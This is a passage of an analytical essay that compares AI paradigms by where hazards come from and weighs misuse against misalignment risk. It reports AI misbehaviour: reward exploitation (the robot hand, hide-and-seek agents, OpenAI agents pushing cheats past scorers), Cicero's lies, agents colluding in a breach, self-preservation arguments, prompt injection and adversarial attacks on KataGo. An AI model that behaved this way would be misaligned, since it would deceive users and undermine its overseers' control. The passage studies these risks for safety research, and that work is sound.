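Supporters of open models reply that wide access also helps the people under attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. AISI adds that organisations can run open models without sending data to an outside company, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights. For example, AuditBench depended on planting behaviours in an open model.

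Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, thinks Delangue's claim is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Firefox result supports him because attackers could use the developers' fixes before users received the update.

Wide access can also expose faults while they are fairly harmless. ChaosGPT drew attention to agents with destructive goals when such agents could barely do anything. This benefit is smaller for faults that worsen as models become more capable. OpenAI found that its models' cheating became more complex as their capabilities grew. The model behind most of the July breach had never been released, so public use could not have exposed its faults beforehand.

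Cost also limits spread, because only a few organisations can afford to train the leading models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. It estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model released about six months later with a similar score. On those figures, the open model matched Grok 4 with about one eighty-sixth of the computing, so the high cost of training leading models gives only brief protection once another developer is willing to follow and publish the weights. But even Kimi K2.5 took far more computing than a hobbyist could afford. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek made most of the open models in these comparisons, so a few companies' decisions about what to publish still strongly affect how quickly dangerous abilities spread.

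## Comparisons across kinds of AI to separate text training from generality

A defender of language models could accept nearly all of this evidence but argue that the hazards come with generality, not from training on human text. If so, an equally general system trained another way would also have them, and avoiding text would not help.

The objection is stronger for abilities that useful work requires, such as knowledge of viruses, than for tendencies such as flattery, so it could hold for only some hazards.

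### What would settle the question

An ideal experiment would vary text training and generality separately. Let H(t, g) be the expected harm from one hazard, where t is 1 for a system trained on human text and 0 otherwise, and g is 1 for a general system and 0 for a narrow or weak one. The harm that text training adds to a general system is

H(1, 1) − H(0, 1)

Current language models provide evidence about H(1, 1). Nobody can measure H(0, 1), because nobody has built a highly general system without human text. What researchers can study is the effect of text on systems that are not general,

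H(1, 0) − H(0, 0)

for example by comparing early language models with game-playing agents. The two differences are equal only if text adds as much harm to a weak system as to a capable one, which is unlikely. A model that imitates a fraudster is a nuisance if it can barely hold a conversation and a threat if it can use a bank account.

Researchers can also keep the design the same and change the training text, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI. This helps show which text causes trouble, but every model in such a comparison has still learned from a great deal of human writing.

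If a narrow system trained without text shows a hazard, text training isn't necessary for that hazard. The absence of a hazard in such a system is weaker evidence that text training causes it, because the system may just be too limited to show it.

### Agents trained on reward

Reward exploitation doesn't require text. The CoastRunners boat and the brick-flipping robot exploited badly chosen rewards, and other agents have exploited flaws in their simulators. In 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters and lock the boxes in place. The seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the designers hadn't realised was possible.

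Training on people's approval can go wrong in a similar way. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. It had no examples of human trickery to copy, but training favoured whatever looked good to the judges, much as it favours flattery in a language model.

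Deception can also come from the rules of a game. Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University announced in 2019, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself, without data from human games. Bluffing is a legitimate move in poker, so this is weak evidence about lying in general, but it shows that a system can learn to mislead an opponent without training on text about deception.

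The source of self-preservation is harder to trace. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives an argument that doesn't depend on text, comparing an RL agent to a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once the bear is grown, it can take the fish. Similarly, a capable agent might realise that its reward is a number in a computer's memory and that it could maximise it by controlling that memory. It would then have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to hide its plan until it could succeed.

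The argument assumes that the agent cares about future reward. Turner's essay and Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) both dispute this, and Drexler holds that RL systems do not seek their rewards. If they are right, the bear is a poor analogy, because a bear wants fish before anyone trains it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whose work AI Frontiers also cites, found some truth in the claim that most goals lead to power-seeking but rejected the conclusion that catastrophe is the default. No experiment has come close to settling this, and the simple agents that exploit their rewards today are unaware that they run on a computer.

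### Go programs that lose to bad players

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs to beat it. These adversaries learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies when they searched ahead.

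The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing too early and repeated the attack. The new adversary instead lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won 95.7% of games against the defended program at a superhuman setting, and 72% against a version without the extra rule that used about 10 million search steps per move.

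Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they did not win by being good at Go. Human experts learned to use the ring trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong Go programs. Versions of KataGo trained to resist the trick still had the weakness.

These results undermine the idea that removing text would make an AI robust. KataGo was vulnerable despite having a simple world, exact rules and constant training against a strong opponent. The attackers could query the network as often as they liked, which many real attackers can't do, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

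A clever opponent can make the Go program KataGo lose, but can't make it do anything other than play Go. Prompt injection can make an email assistant forward the user's files. Learned systems in general seem to blunder under attack, but the danger of a stranger redirecting one to a new task depends on its ability to take instructions and do many things.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems influence people without being able to write. A basic one uses records of who clicked on what to rank posts or videos by how likely a user is to engage with them. If its designers train it to maximise clicks over a long period, it may get more of them by changing what the user likes.

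Suppose someone clicks on 10% of the calm news stories they see and 8% of the angry ones. A system trained only to get the next click would show calm stories. Now suppose that ten angry stories would give the user a taste for them and raise the click rate to 15%. Over 100 stories, calm news would get 10 clicks. Angry news would get

10 × 0.08 + 90 × 0.15 = 14.3

so a system that maximised total clicks would learn to create the taste. The numbers are invented, but the example needs no human text in training and no understanding of anger.

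Real-world studies suggest that engagement-based ranking affects what people see and how long they stay on a platform, but its effect on what they believe is less certain. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified angry posts and hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. During the 2020 American election, Guess and colleagues moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

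A recommender can only choose among posts that people have already written, while a language model can write a new reply to each objection. Text training therefore adds to the hazard of influence, even though the reward alone can create the incentive to influence people.

### Text training without much ability

Very weak text-trained systems can also copy human faults. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan examined word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that appear near it in web text. The embeddings reproduced biases that psychologists had measured in people, including racial and gender stereotypes. They couldn't answer questions or follow instructions, so generality can't have caused the biases.

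GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, wrote fluent paragraphs but easily drifted off topic. OpenAI withheld the largest version for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 and similar models could produce abusive text even from innocuous prompts.

Nobody could have used GPT-2 to run a long attack on a corporate network or troubleshoot a virology experiment. Those hazards appeared as models became more capable, although the basic training task stayed the same. Prompt injection also became a serious concern only after developers trained models to follow instructions and gave them tools. But even the early models reproduced prejudices from their training text. This is fairly good evidence that models get human vices from text, and that the damage those vices can do depends on the models'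 ability. The later models also had more text, more parameters and more post-training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality.

### Cicero's two kinds of falsehood

Cicero, Meta's 2022 Diplomacy agent, was a narrow system that combined a planner with a language model trained on messages from human games. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

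Meta tried to make Cicero honest by having its messages reflect the moves it planned, but a 2023 survey of AI deception by Park, Goldstein and colleagues found cases where Cicero misled people. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack England and then assured England of its support. Another time, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

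The excuse almost certainly came from training on text, since it had no obvious value in the game and people often say such things when they leave an online game. The betrayal of England is different because Diplomacy rewards betrayal, so an agent trained only to win could learn to make false promises if it could make promises at all. The planner could also change its plan after the language model had sent an honest message, and nothing in the design penalized breaking a promise.

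Cicero also shows why developers want human data. Meta had earlier trained an agent without human data on a version of Diplomacy that has no messages. It played well against copies of itself but badly among agents trained on human games, because it had developed its own conventions. An AI that has to work with people may need to learn from them in some form, which would make a general system trained without human data harder to build and perhaps harder for people to live with.

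### Why some researchers fear reinforcement learning more

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that the likely alternatives to language models would be far more dangerous. He considers an AI that can run companies for years or invent new sciences. It can't be choosing its actions at random, and Byrnes thinks there are only two practical ways it could find good ones. The AI might predict what a skilled person would do and do the same, or it might search for actions that bring about the outcomes it prefers.

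Byrnes argues that an imitator tends to pick up human restraint along with human skill, whereas a searcher will use any method that works. A searcher given a rule against lying can learn to avoid getting caught instead. He counts RL agents and planners, including LeCun's objective-driven design, among these dangerous searchers.

His evidence is mainly the experience of people who built such systems, and he refers readers to DeepMind's 2020 collection of agents that exploited their objectives. These examples support his claim that searchers take shortcuts, but they don't show that a far more capable searcher would be ruthless towards people, since most of these agents had no information about people.

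Byrnes is not reassured by language models either. He expects that imitation alone will never produce superintelligence, and that developers will modify language models to search for outcomes or replace them with something that does. In a footnote, he claims that today's models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining. A commenter objected that RL makes up a growing share of their training. If the commenter is right, today's models already search for outcomes to some extent. The OpenAI agents that spent days trying to get a cheat past a scoring program fit that description quite well.

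Brandes distinguishes safer from more dangerous kinds of training within the language-model paradigm. *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, a 2023 post, argues that predicting human text puts little pressure on a model to exceed human ability, and that people can read the text it works in. In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), Brandes accepts RL that makes a model more helpful but objects to RL that rewards it for solving hard problems. Such training rewards planning ahead, as well as any chain of thought that leads to the right answer, whether or not the words reflect the model's reasoning.

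One commenter preferred RL and a visible chain of thought to a larger network that reached the same level of ability without them, because more of the reasoning would be in text. Brandes replied that the comparison shouldn't assume a fixed level of ability, since the priority should be to stay below a dangerous one. Which view is more relevant depends largely on whether developers will reach the same level of ability anyway, as the commenter's comparison assumes, or might stop before it.

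Both Byrnes and Brandes regard text prediction as the safer part of today's hybrids. *AI Safety* (2026) puts more blame on it, and suggests that imitation of human drives could explain misbehaviour that doesn't help a model achieve its user's goal, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI. Such cases help distinguish imitation from search as the cause, because a searcher has an obvious reason to protect itself but often none to protect another system. However, RL that taught agents to cooperate could produce the same behaviour, so these cases are only suggestive.

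### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's group thinks imitation and reward are both dangerous and wants to avoid them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit he helps to lead, describes Scientist AI, a system that learns from human text by trying to explain it. Scientist AI would therefore keep text training but replace the aim of writing what a person would write next.

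Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the formal version. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans". A language model learns that people write such sentences. Scientist AI would instead receive a record that a particular author made this claim on a particular date, and would treat the truth of the claim as unknown. Its Predictor, Q, estimates the probability that a statement y is true in a context x:

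Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

where P₀ is the probability distribution before training and D is the collection of records. An author's wish to survive would become a fact to explain, not a pattern to continue. Training would also never reward the Predictor for what happened after somebody used its answers, so it would have no incentive to manipulate them.

When the system has to act, ordinary software would call the Predictor and check each proposed action. It would withhold an answer if giving it raised the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α, compared with staying silent:

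ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of harm if the system answers, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. With a threshold α of 2, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a difference of about 2.3, but release one that raised it from 30% to 50%, a difference of about 0.85. The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal, as it does with LeCun's guardrail costs.

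The main safety theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm despite the guardrail, the Predictor would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If 50 answers all had to be wrong in the same direction, each with an independent one-half chance, the probability would be about 10⁻¹⁵. But a network's errors are rarely independent, and one misunderstanding could affect all 50 answers. The theorem has to assume that dangerous patterns are rare to begin with and that training doesn't greatly favour them.

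Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse and honest mistakes from their guarantee. They specify what the step that turns raw text into records must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for it. Much of the difficulty lies in that step, because it has to distinguish direct observations from people's claims across a huge collection of text.

The Scientist AI design addresses sycophancy and drives copied from humans, but not dangerous knowledge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that somebody could use a Scientist AI to design a bioweapon or write propaganda. It also concedes that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. A language agent's scaffold runs much the same loop. The paper proposes using another copy of the system to vet questions and answers,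 but this defence works only while the operator leaves it switched on.

### Drexler's services

Drexler proposes getting general ability from a large and growing collection of services, including services that develop new services. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described agents as useful products of such a system, not its centre. Translation is one of his examples. A translation service may need broad knowledge of the world to work well, but its job ends when it has translated the text.

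This design also allows text training, since translation systems learn from text, but it limits each system's purpose. A translation system with a hidden tendency to cause harm would have fewer chances to act on it than an agent with a company's passwords.

Drexler acknowledges that these services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower bad actors. He also leaves open what conditions would prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging across the services as a whole. He expects collusion between them to be fragile and easy to disrupt, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that even narrow systems might collude. The breach of Hugging Face is discouraging because agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to exchange messages. But they were general agents built on a few related models, and Drexler's services would be more varied and have narrower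 jobs.

The most practical objection is that people want agents. A commenter on Brandes's post argued that customers want a system that does their work rather than one that tells them how to do it. Someone who wants an AI to earn money overnight, for example, won't be satisfied with a list of services to combine by hand. The commenter also argued that some people would build agents even if the law forbade it, and ChaosGPT supports that prediction.

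The objection applies to every alternative that is useful enough, but systems still differ in how much work it takes to turn them into an agent. A language model needs only a short software loop, while a collection of services with fixed inputs and outputs needs someone to write the software that connects them. Language models can now write much of that software, so the extra work protects the public less while language models remain available.

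### The likely source of each hazard

Every comparison is incomplete because there is no general AI system trained without text, and today's hybrids combine text training with RL in ways that make their effects hard to separate. The alternatives also haven't been tested against language models of equal ability. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that, as far as its authors know, nobody has tried the methods behind Scientist AI at the scale of frontier models.

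The ratings in the table concern the source of each hazard, not how serious it is.

| Hazard | Likely source | Strength of the evidence about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous scientific knowledge | Generality, but the choice of training text affects how much a model has | Fairly strong: filtering works in small models, and biological design tools pose similar risks without human prose |
| Hacking skill | Generality, through skill at coding | Moderate: nobody has removed security text from a frontier coding model and tested its hacking |
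| Persuasion | Text for the skill, post-training for some of its strength | Moderate: trials measure the effect well, but no comparable system lacks text |
| Sycophancy | Training on approval, with some imitation | Fairly strong: the robot hand learned to please its judges without text |
| Human prejudices and malicious personas | Text, which post-training can strengthen or suppress | Fairly strong: weak text models copy prejudice, and emergent misalignment involves features for villains |
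| Reward exploitation | RL and badly chosen rewards | Strong: many agents without text do it |
| Self-preservation | Disputed between imitation and the pursuit of other goals | Weak: mostly theory and staged tests |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | Instruction-following and a shared channel for instructions and data | Fairly strong: separating the channels stops many attacks |
| Blunders under attack | Learned systems in general | Strong: KataGo fails despite superhuman play |
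| False accounts of its own reasoning | Imitation of human explanations, and possibly RL | Moderate: researchers have traced only a few examples in detail |
| No readable objective | Trained neural networks in general | Strong: the same problem affects RL agents without text |
| Rapid spread as agents | Generality, made easier by a text interface | Moderate: Go programs spread quickly too, but can't become general agents |

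## Arguments about trading misuse risk against misalignment risk

A property such as obedience can reduce misalignment and increase misuse, so knowing where each hazard comes from doesn't settle which kind of AI is safer overall. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini left misuse out of their case for language agents, and other philosophers have since asked whether including it would reverse their conclusion.

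### Yum's argument from easy alignment

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2024), Yum accepts that language agents make alignment easier and treats this as a reason for concern. His argument has three premises.

- Language agents make it easier to align AI with human intentions.
- If so, they also make it easier to align AI with intentions that are likely to lead to harm for humanity.
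- If so, they make it more likely that somebody will develop such harmful systems, and probable that the language-agent approach does humanity more harm than good.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them.

Yum takes the premise that alignment is easy from his opponents, whose own case depends on it. Others can reject it, because the RL that now shapes language models may change how they interpret instructions, and a terrorist would then have trouble directing them too. Yum adds that more people will attempt misuse if they merely believe alignment is easy. He is probably right, but a failed attempt may do little damage. For example, when someone told ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, it produced some threatening tweets.

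The premise about harmful intentions seems obvious, since harmful intentions are a subset of all intentions. Yum gives the example of someone who wants to spread a falsehood and has an agent write millions of fake news articles promoting it. He also includes less sinister people, such as mischievous teenagers, or a well-meaning supporter of a political party who doesn't realise that malicious people run it.

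But a system that is easier to direct overall may not be equally easy to direct toward every goal. Developers train models to help with spreadsheets and refuse to help with weapons, and where this works, malicious users gain less than everyone else. Yum replies that people get around refusals. He cites a journalist who at first failed to get ChatGPT to write a phishing email, then easily got a convincing tech-support note urging her editor to install an update. In the later computer-based biology tests, most novices with models reported no difficulty with safeguards, which supports his point. The premise holds, but how much easier language agents make harmful projects depends on the safeguards.

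The last premise combines a weaker claim with a stronger one. The weaker claim, which Yum calls his official claim, is that easier alignment makes it more likely that malicious people will build harmful AI. He notes that this doesn't imply that language agents are bad overall. The stronger claim is that language agents probably are bad overall, and he calls his case for it speculative. A reader can accept the weaker claim and still reject the premise, and with it the conclusion.

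For the modest claim, Yum points to people with strong reasons to build harmful AI, including armies, criminals and governments that want to control their populations. Some would act only in self-defence, but this could still drive an arms race. Plain language also removes an obstacle for people who can't program. He also argues that agents with readable plans could encourage misuse. An organisation that wanted AI to help it build a bioweapon might hesitate for fear of an accident, but go ahead if it could read the agent's plans, or thought it could.

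Yum offers three reasons to expect net harm. No benefit of AI would guarantee humanity's survival forever, but a bioweapon could cause extinction in a single event. Harmful uses may also arrive sooner, because a company selling a cancer-detection system has to satisfy regulators and a criminal doesn't. Finally, doing damage is easier than sustaining a benefit, since a diagnostic system needs continual work as new forms of disease appear.

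Yum fears that language agents could create a problem like the one in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. Banning them would then have required measures as drastic as closing university physics departments.

### Kirk-Giannini's reply

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious risk and that reducing misalignment may sometimes increase it. The disagreement is over net harm. Kirk-Giannini argues that we have to compare an alignment strategy with a baseline, and suggests a world where AI research continues at its normal pace and nobody adopts the strategy. To a first approximation, the strategy improves safety if

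P(safe outcome | strategy) > P(safe outcome | baseline)

Yum instead lists good and bad outcomes of well-aligned AI and judges that the bad ones outweigh the good. His list includes surveillance, cyberattacks, cancer detection and economic growth. Kirk-Giannini objects that most of these would probably happen anyway, because they depend on general progress in computer vision and language models. Only the difference that the strategy makes should count. If outcome i has value vᵢ, and we assume for simplicity that the strategy doesn't change that value, the total is

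Σᵢ [P(i | strategy) − P(i | baseline)] · vᵢ

Suppose mass surveillance has a 60% chance of happening without the strategy and a 62% chance with it (these numbers are invented). Only the two-percentage-point increase counts against the strategy.

The list also has to be complete. Yum includes advanced bioweapons but leaves out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, the outcome that the language-agent strategy is supposed to make less likely. He comes closest to addressing it when he argues that misaligned systems often fail harmlessly. His examples include a program for writing Christmas carols that produced nonsense and a virtual assistant that gave unhelpful answers about where to find cheese. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who worry about misalignment are worried instead about agents that competently pursue unintended goals. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were much more like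 these than like the carol-writing program.

Yum's point about irreversible harm is much weaker once the list includes misalignment, because extinction caused by a rogue AI would be as permanent as extinction caused by a bioweapon. His other two reasons compare harms with benefits, and don't show that language agents would increase misuse risk by more than they reduce misalignment risk.

Kirk-Giannini's baseline may be wrong to assume that AI research would continue at its normal pace without alignment techniques, because these techniques are a large part of what makes models worth paying for. A base model that answers a question by repeating it would attract few customers. If alignment work attracts investment and gives more people access to capable models, an estimate of its overall effect on risk should include those consequences, which could increase both misuse and misalignment risk.

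The reply also leaves open whether language agents make the world safer, and only sets out what Yum would have to show. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's illustrative figures, language agents cut misalignment risk from about 10% to 1.9% or 0.05%. Language agents would then be worse overall only if they raised the chance of an equally bad misuse catastrophe by at least roughly 8 to 10 percentage points. For someone who starts from 1% and makes the same proportional cuts, a rise of about one point would be enough. People who were less worried about misalignment to begin with therefore have more reason to agree with Yum.

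Nothing in this exchange refutes Yum's modest claim, though nobody has measured the size of the effect. The espionage campaign run with Claude is consistent with the claim, but the laboratory trial with novices left the amount of uplift uncertain. His claim of net harm might still be true, but his argument doesn't support it. Yum himself thinks it would be rash to conclude that people should avoid language agents entirely.

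### The alignment dilemma

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines the same conflict for future AI that is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. A misaligned system of this kind may take control from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal, while an aligned one may be used by its operators to take control themselves.

They take the second possibility partly from Friederich, who argued in 2023 that a completely aligned system, by definition, does whatever its operators want. Such a system might give a few people more power than any existing technology can. On this view, the danger of misuse could also last longer than the danger of misalignment. Developers might solve alignment once and for all, but an obedient and very powerful system would remain dangerous for as long as it existed, because its operators could change their minds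 or lose control of it to somebody worse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take both misuse and misalignment seriously but don't think either is certain. A misaligned system with an open-ended goal, such as maximising pleasure, can always use more resources, so it has more reason to seize power than one with a closed-ended goal, such as having fun tonight. A system that runs on habits triggered by particular situations might also seek power less persistently than one that plans. But they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems that plan and have open-ended goals.

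They also find a gap in Friederich's argument from definition, because a system's effect on other people depends on whose goals it serves. A system that serves only group A gives people outside A no protection, but if A includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside it to exploit. Alignment therefore doesn't have to lead to misuse. This is of limited practical help, because somebody would still have to decide what the system should do when members of such a large group disagree. And as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, people could retrain the system to serve a smaller group.

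Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned system has goals that match people's current ones and keeps them even if people change their minds, while a dynamically aligned system updates its goals as people's goals change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a would-be dictator, who needs a system that will follow a long plan as it develops. A statically aligned system is harder to use this way, but it can become misaligned as people's goals change. Current language models seem to have some of each kind of alignment, since training gives them fairly stable habits of refusal and each prompt gives them a new goal.

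Alignment can also be partial. A system might be aligned well enough not to take over but too poorly to carry out a complicated crime. Or it might be reliable enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still liable to escape control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore describe the tradeoff as context-dependent. Other things being equal, better alignment lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of misuse, but the size of each effect depends on the system and on who can use it. Researchers have to investigate these effects by experiment, because their size doesn't follow from the definition of alignment.

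### Techniques that could help with misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then argue that several of the techniques alignment researchers use probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse because they give people finer control over what a system does.

| Technique | What it involves | How it could help with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| RL from human feedback and similar methods | Training a model on people's judgements of its answers | A more helpful and honest model gives better help with harmful projects too |
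| Constitutional AI | Having a language model supply the feedback, guided by written principles | It becomes easier to train a model to follow any principles, including bad ones |
| Representation engineering | Adding patterns to a network's internal activity to change its behaviour | The same method can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power |
| Corrigibility | Designing a system to accept correction from people | Whoever controls the system can give it new goals |

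The danger of misuse depends on what access people have to a model. Anybody who can send it a prompt can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it with feedback requires permission to fine-tune it, and representation engineering requires access to its internal activity. Usually only the developer has access to that activity, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it too. Developers train models to be harmless, which makes misuse harder, but a small amount of further training can undo this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged in 2022 that the method could make harmful systems easier to train.

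Their argument is mostly conceptual and is about systems that don't exist yet, but experiments on current models make it more plausible. For example, a propagandist could use the methods that gave the AuditBench models their hidden political preferences.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that catastrophic misuse of a system with no alignment would be extremely hard, because nobody could predict what the system would do. This is convincing for operations in which an agent has to follow a plan for days, but less convincing when someone wants dangerous knowledge from a model, because a model that follows instructions badly may still produce useful text about a virus.

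The tradeoff could also affect some alternatives to language agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that making a system less agentic lowers misalignment risk but raises misuse risk, because a passive system, unlike a very capable agent, could not have the goal of resisting misuse. A non-agentic predictor such as Scientist AI would therefore depend on its guardrail and access controls to prevent misuse. Today's agents are not capable enough to have this advantage, and they may be easier to misuse than simple chatbots because attackers have more ways to reach them.

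Some safety work seems to avoid the tradeoff. Robustness research aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. If it succeeded, jailbreaks would fail, and nobody would gain a new way to change the system's goals. But a perfectly robust system would be hard to redirect if its goals were wrong from the start. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend work on AI control, which tries to keep a system safe even if it is working against its operators. Filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data also seems to avoid the tradeoff, because it removes a harmful ability without making the model easier to steer.

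They are more hopeful about policies that reduce both risks. Slowing a race between developers would leave more time for every kind of safety work. Independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who rent computing power could also help with both.

Open-weight releases make misuse easier, but they also keep a few companies from holding all the power. Such a concentration of power could itself lead to catastrophic misuse.

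### Ways that misuse and misalignment can increase together

Misuse can cause misalignment, though the dilemma treats them as alternatives. People who want to misuse AI are unlikely to be careful about alignment. Suppose a criminal trains a model to attack computer networks by rewarding it for breaking into systems, copying itself and avoiding detection. The model could keep behaving this way after it reaches the intended target, and might spread to systems that the criminal never meant to attack.

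Language models may be especially prone to this because of emergent misalignment. A criminal who fine-tuned an open-weight model to write malware might get a model that was also hostile to its owner, though none of the experiments on insecure code and bad advice tested this case directly.

The change could also be gradual. A dictator might use an obedient system to watch for rivals, then let it make more decisions because it reacts faster than officials do. Eventually the dictator might be unable to take back that authority. Misuse would then have led to a loss of control, and a developer who tested only whether the system obeyed its operator would have had no warning.

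### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple model can show how these arguments fit together. It compares two paradigms that do equally useful work. Paradigm A is easy to direct in plain language, and paradigm B is harder to direct. The probabilities in the model are invented and do not estimate the risk from any real system.

| Paradigm | Misalignment catastrophe | Misuse catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
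| A | 5% | 4% |
| B | 12% | 1% |

If m is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, u is the chance of a misuse catastrophe and the two are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − m)(1 − u)

This gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 = 8.8% for A and 1 − 0.88 × 0.99 = 12.9% for B. A is safer overall even though a misuse catastrophe is four times as likely with A as with B. To find the point where A loses its advantage, we keep its misalignment risk at 5% and set the two totals equal:

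u = 1 − (0.88 × 0.99) / 0.95 ≈ 8.3%

Yum's modest claim requires only that A has a higher misuse risk than B. His claim of net harm requires a misuse risk above 8.3%, more than double the figure in the table.

**Severity.** These totals treat every catastrophe as equally bad. If a misuse catastrophe is s times as bad as a misalignment catastrophe, the expected harm is proportional to m + s × u. In percentage points, that is 5 + 4s for A and 12 + s for B, so B is better if s is more than 7/3, or about 2.3. Somebody who thinks misuse would kill millions while misalignment would kill everyone would set s well below 1, which favours A. Somebody who considers a permanent global dictatorship much worse than extinction might prefer B.

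If the two catastrophes are not independent, the total risk, meaning the chance of at least one, is the sum of the two risks minus the chance of both. The chance of both can't be greater than the smaller risk, so the total must be between 5% and 9% for A and between 12% and 13% for B. Correlation alone therefore can't make A riskier than B, but one risk could also increase the other. If criminals' careless versions of A raised its misalignment risk from 5% to more than about 9.3%, A would lose its advantage.

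**Time.** Suppose that the misalignment risk occurs once, when people first build the system, but the misuse risk recurs every decade. After n decades the totals are

A: 1 − 0.95 × 0.96ⁿ

B: 1 − 0.88 × 0.99ⁿ

A is safer for about 25 years, and B is safer after that. After 50 years, the total risk is 22.5% for A and 16.3% for B. Someone who expects society to get better at preventing misuse should assume that misuse risk falls each decade, which would delay or eliminate the crossover.

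Halving A's misuse risk reduces its total risk from 8.8% to 6.9%, and halving B's misalignment risk reduces its total from 12.9% to 6.9%. The ranking therefore depends partly on which risk developers can reduce more easily. Reducing one risk can also increase the other. A system that could refuse its own operator would be harder to misuse, but it might also refuse a legitimate correction. If this ability halved A's misuse risk, it would lower A's total risk as long as A's misalignment risk stayed below about 6.9%.

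The example also assumes that A is unavailable once developers choose B. If people had already downloaded A, they could keep misusing it after developers switched to B. Combining A's 4% misuse risk with both of B's risks gives a total of 1 − 0.88 × 0.99 × 0.96 = 16.4%, even if the old copies of A pose no misalignment risk. B's lower misuse risk would then make little difference, because anyone planning an attack could use A.
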